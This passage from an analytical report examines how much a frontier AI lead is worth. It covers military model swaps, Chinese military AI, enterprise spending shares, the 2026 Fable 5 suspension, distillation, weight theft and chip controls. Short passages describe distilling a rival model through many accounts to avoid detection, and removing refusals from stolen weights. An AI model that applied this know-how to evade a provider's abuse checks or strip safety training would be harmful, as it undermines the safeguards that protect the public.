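The replacement of Claude gives a rough idea of how quickly the US military can change models. The Pentagon took about seven months from the formal designation to remove Claude from all its systems, though Maven was faster. That is about as long as the Chinese lag. An ordinary upgrade should be easier, because it doesn't require bringing a new supplier onto the network or finding every place where the old one's software is hidden. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. During the Iran war, technical experts working beside staff at the military's transport headquarters built prototypes of dozens of apps (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside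 Transcom operators*). This suggests that software can change within a war, though a prototype isn't a tool that soldiers can rely on.

"Effectively meaningless" is therefore too strong for an army that already has data connections, networks and trained users. Such an army could have a better model than its rival for several months, and again when the next model arrives. The claim is much more accurate for armed forces still installing their first system, because saving a year in approvals would help them more than having a model seven months newer.

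A better model gives a large military advantage only if it improves something that decides battles. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them fastest and has the best operational data. This is probably right for summarising reports or planning routes, where an older model can already do most of the task. It may be wrong for hacking, where the newest models have sometimes completed attacks that earlier ones could not.

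### Chinese military use of AI models

In 2024, researchers linked to China's armed forces described ChatBIT, a military assistant they had built by retraining an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model. That version was well behind the frontier, but it let them experiment without waiting for China to produce a leading model.

Since then DeepSeek's models have become a common choice. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research group, which found that DeepSeek had become part of efforts to modernise China's military healthcare. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms company Norinco had shown a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take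 human planners 48 hours. Like Sankar's figures, this is a claim about speed from people who built the system, and it doesn't show whether the assessments are good.

Dotterrer argues that China's main strength is in adoption, because its government has designed its institutions to move commercial technology into military use quickly. Chinese officials also review AI models before their public release, which may save time later. A Chinese company would find it much harder than Anthropic to refuse its government. These are reasons to expect China to adopt AI faster, but no public record shows how long a new DeepSeek model takes to reach a Chinese military headquarters, or whether officers there use it.

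The delays in replacing Claude became public because American officials have to answer to courts, reporters and Congress. China's delays are mostly secret, and its armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have no recent combat record to judge its systems by.

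## Companies: what a better model wins and how followers catch up

Companies can switch AI suppliers much faster than armies can, and their spending shows which models they prefer. If the best model won the whole market, most of the money would go to whoever had just released it. In 2026 Anthropic, which often had the top-ranked model, earned more than half the money in some markets, but its customers spent far less on its strongest model than on its cheaper ones.

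### Who gets the money

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that Anthropic's share of what companies spend to connect language models to their own software rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27 to 31 percent and Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Menlo invests in Anthropic, but Anthropic's share is even larger in data from Vercel, which runs a service that passes software developers' requests on to hundreds of models. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 65 percent of spending on the service in July, for 30 percent of the tokens.

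These shares could also reflect good tools or good salespeople, so changes in revenue after a release are better evidence that better models bring in money. Hammond (2026) reports in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35 percent in less than two months that summer, after a slow first half of the year. Hammond's sources credited the rise to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July.

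An AI supplier's market position can change greatly within a year. According to data from Ramp, a business payments company, cited by VentureBeat (2026), the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose from 8 percent in April 2025 to 34 percent in April 2026.

Many customers can switch models easily. On Vercel's service, switching takes one line of code. Among teams that used the service heavily in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix. Models added to the service in the previous six months handled 81 percent of July's tokens. Vercel's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so other companies probably switch more slowly.

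Most customers can split their work among several models, so easy switching doesn't send it all to the best one. High-volume tasks run on more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*.

Customers also switch to worse models. Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1 percent to about a quarter. The Decoder (2026) notes that DeepSeek's V4 does not match the best Western models but costs a fraction as much. Such gains may not last. After DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, the share of American companies paying it reached 0.3 percent but soon fell back to 0.1 percent.

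### When the best model is worth its price

Claude Fable 5 was the top-ranked model in the summer of 2026 and one of the most expensive, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month back on sale, and 11.4 percent of the money they spent. Businesses spent about a third more on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than on Fable 5. Sol was nearly as good and cost half as much. By late August, businesses were also spending more on Anthropic's Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model released in late July.

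Fable did better on Vercel's service, where it accounted for 13.2 percent of all spending in July and about a fifth of spending on Anthropic's models. Price was probably not the only obstacle elsewhere. Some companies disliked that Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

A formula from PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches investments, helps explain who pays for the best model. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so a completed task costs the price of one attempt divided by p. PitchBook argues that a model at a quarter of the price that needs three attempts is not cheaper. By the formula it is still 25 percent cheaper than a model that succeeds every time, but the formula leaves out the cost of checking. Suppose a person has to spend $2 worth of time checking each attempt:

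| | Strong model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one attempt | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 33% |
| Cost per success, tokens only | $1.11 | $0.75 |
| Cost per success, with checking | $3.33 | $6.75 |

The strong model is worth its price when checking the output is expensive or a missed error does a lot of damage. PitchBook adds that a model which misreads a task tends to misread it again, so the cheap model may need more attempts than the formula predicts.

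Spending fits this pattern fairly well. Anthropic took more than 80 percent of the money that Vercel's customers spent on coding in July, although DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens. These customers seem to send routine work to the cheap model and difficult work to the expensive one. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer support's share was 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, expects support teams to choose cheaper and faster models.

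Some companies now make a cheaper model the default for all their staff. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the share of tokens going to the strongest American models fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent. Those models still accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October. So most of the money goes to models at or near the frontier, but there is a limit to what customers will pay for the last improvement in capability.

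### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government accidentally tested how much a one-step lead is worth to a company. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government, fearing that attackers could get around Fable's safeguards, barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable or to Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everybody, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government then relaxed the controls, and Fable returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

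The suspension took away Anthropic's newest model, but customers could still use the one before it, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's other models. The table combines Hammond's revenue figures with data from Ramp and Vercel, including Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026).

| Anthropic's position | May | June | July |
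|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on Vercel | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that pay Anthropic | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| Annualised revenue | $47 billion | Growth slowed | $65 billion |

Anthropic's loss was small and brief. The dip in its share on Vercel may be chance, since the share had also been 61 percent in April. Hammond attributes most of the slowdown in June's revenue growth to the suspension. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on payments with one company's cards, shows Anthropic retaking the lead from OpenAI in July.

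The suspension is weaker evidence of what happens when a company loses its lead for longer. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anybody had built a product around it. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which kept Anthropic's strongest rival from taking full advantage of the suspension. After GPT-5.6 became widely available, Anthropic dropped a plan to remove Fable from its subscriptions. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought competition from OpenAI had made that plan untenable.

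Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also came out during the suspension. On OpenRouter, another service that lets developers choose among models, Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 percent at the end of June, while GLM's rose to 6.7 percent. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's loss to GLM. But GLM-5.2 would have attracted users even without the suspension, and GLM gained more than twice as much as Anthropic lost, so other companies must have lost share too.

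When Fable came back, Vercel's customers used it about as much per day as before, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. This doesn't prove that the original teams had left. Fable was on sale for all of July but only three or four days in June, so ten times as many teams may have tried it in July, including all the original ones.

### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation lets a follower copy some of the leader's ability without seeing the inside of its model. The follower first writes many prompts about the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs. It sends them to the leader's model, often through many accounts so that no single one looks suspicious, and saves the answers. It then discards bad answers, which it can do automatically for programming by running the code.

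The follower next trains its own model to produce the remaining answers one token at a time. If the model gives the next token of an answer a probability q, its loss is −ln q, and training adjusts the model to reduce that loss. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, cuts the loss from 1.61 to 0.22. Over millions of answers, these corrections teach the model how the leader's model approaches problems, along with its style and some of its mistakes. The follower can also have the leader's model grade answers from the follower's model and then train on the grades.

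The answers are cheap compared with the research behind them. At Fable's prices, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, plus a little for the prompts. But the follower still needs a good model to start from, engineers who can choose the right prompts, and enough chips for the training. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that distillation replaces only part of the training process.

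A follower that trains on the answers of the leader's model also won't learn skills that are missing from those answers. This may be why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general tasks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, from which Anthropic's filters would have removed advanced attacks. This explanation can't apply to every Chinese model, though, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than overall.

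Distillation can sometimes produce a student that matches or beats its teacher. Suppose the leader's model has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem of a certain kind. If the follower asks for ten independent answers to each problem and keeps only those that pass a test, it will have a correct solution to about 97 percent of the problems. A model trained on these solutions may beat the teacher's 30 percent. This works only where a computer can recognise a right answer, and the follower still can't collect solutions to problems the teacher never solves.

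All three leading American developers have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers.

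Kimi K3 probably did not get most of its ability from training on Fable's answers, because the public could use Fable for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have collected millions of answers in that time and used them in the last stage of training, but it must have built most of the model earlier. It might also have used answers from older Claude models.

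McGuire points out that Kimi K3 often calls itself Claude and writes like Fable. The name is weak evidence of copying, because the web is full of text that Claude has written. DeepSeek made a similar argument in 2025, when it was suspected of copying OpenAI's models. It said that it had not deliberately trained on their output, but that web pages in its training data contained answers from them. This could explain a borrowed name or turn of phrase, but not thousands of false accounts, if Anthropic identified their owners correctly.

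### Stolen models and shared ideas

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets all its abilities at once, including those its owner blocks, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. A thief can also steal a model that its owner has not released.

The five-level security scale that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Level three should stop most criminal gangs and dishonest employees, while level four should stop ordinary operations by the most capable states. The report lists 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. It recommends keeping the weights on a few closely guarded systems, giving very few people access to them, and encrypting them even while the model is running. These measures slow research, which makes them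 unattractive to a company in a race.

When Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, it did not claim it could stop the most capable states. One of its new measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief could copy a model with a trillion one-byte parameters in 22 hours at 100 million bits a second, but would need 93 days at one million bits a second, which gives the defenders much more time to notice. The limit might not stop an employee with physical access from carrying the weights out on a disk.

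Companies have lost control of models in simpler ways. Meta's first Llama model leaked online in March 2023, about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers. A state that stole a better model would probably keep quiet about it, so it is unclear from public records how often such thefts happen.

Much of what followers need is public. DeepSeek has published detailed accounts of how it builds its models, and Moonshot used much the same design for its earlier Kimi K2. A Chinese company can therefore catch up with help from other Chinese companies as well as American ones. Open publication also helps the leader, because American developers can read the same papers while publishing less themselves.

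People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Someone who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without copying any files. Researchers elsewhere may also discover the same method independently, and the leader can do little about that except move on to the next idea.

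### Whose chips?

Kimi K3 may depend more on American hardware than earlier Chinese models did, even though it looks like a success for Chinese independence. McGuire notes that it is too large to run on an ordinary computer. It needs advanced data-centre chips, and American companies designed almost all of these. The White House says that its developer, Moonshot, also trained it on American chips in Thailand that export controls should have kept from the company.

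If this is right, the closer a Chinese company gets to the frontier, the more American chips it needs to train its models and serve its customers. This would also explain why Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for Kimi K3, more than OpenAI and Anthropic charge for some versions of their leading models.

In at least one counterexample, the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). This shows that a company can build a competitive model without American hardware, but not that China can make enough of these chips for all its developers or that a model trained on them can reach the frontier.

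A company that releases its model's weights lets American cloud providers run the model on their own chips, so it can reach customers around the world without owning a large data centre. Chip controls therefore slow Chinese companies' training of new models more than they limit how many people use the finished ones. But the American provider may keep most of what its customers pay to use the model.

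### Staying close or winning the users

McGuire thinks China is using every available means to stay only six to eight months behind, and is becoming more dependent on American technology in the process. A follower that only copies stays behind by at least the time it takes to copy, as the Soviet Union did with American computers.

Chinese companies also do their own research. DeepSeek, for example, has published methods it developed itself, and a company can combine such research with what it learns from several American models. If the United States cut off both the models' answers and the chips, Chinese companies would have to develop their own substitutes, which might eventually make China less dependent on the United States.

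Gul thinks it may be a mistake to watch for one Chinese company to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic. China has dozens of companies building competitive models, so the failure of one or two would hardly matter, and different companies could beat the Americans at different things. ByteDance's Seedance already earns more than any other video model on Vercel's service. Xiaomi, another Chinese company, started releasing language models in 2025, and within a year its models handled nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter.

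Cheap open-weight models are now widely used. They handled 11 percent of Vercel's tokens in April and 36 percent in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a record 62 percent on 22 August. Customers also know that a model they have downloaded can't be switched off by a government the way Fable was.

Menlo estimates that open models' share of American companies' tokens grew from 11 to 19 percent in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70, according to Menlo's findings as reported in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). That difference is enough to explain why open models' share of spending is so much smaller than their share of tokens. Chinese companies' models received 89 percent of the spending on open models, or less than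 4 percent of total spending.

Most customers have not left the American companies either. In August, only 6.4 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI used services that offer a choice of open models. The businesses using these services in June spent about 23 times as much per employee on AI as the median business, and 96 percent of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They seem to use cheap models alongside expensive ones, which lets them do work that would otherwise cost too much.

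Low revenue makes it harder for a company to pay for its next generation of models. When customers run the company's open-weight model on someone else's computers, the company gets little of the income or experience that, in RAND's model, can widen a lead. A follower could therefore win most of the world's users and still lack the money to overtake the leader.

But cheap rivals could also reduce the leader's income without taking its customers. Menlo estimates that companies spend $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that goes into developing models. If competition cut prices by 40 percent and customers bought no more than before, the $1.70 would fall to $1.02, which would also have to cover the cost of running the models. Prices in Ramp's data did fall by 41 percent between March and September 2026, but customers bought far more tokens as a result. Ramp found that prices fell mainly because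 American companies cut them and customers chose those companies' cheaper models, rather than because of open or Chinese models. Competition among the leaders may therefore threaten their income more than competition from China does.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 could change this. In July, open models' share of spending on Vercel more than doubled to 8.6 percent. These two models accounted for over 90 percent of the growth, even though their price per token was more than eleven times DeepSeek's. Some customers will evidently pay well for a model that is six months behind if it is good enough for their hardest work.
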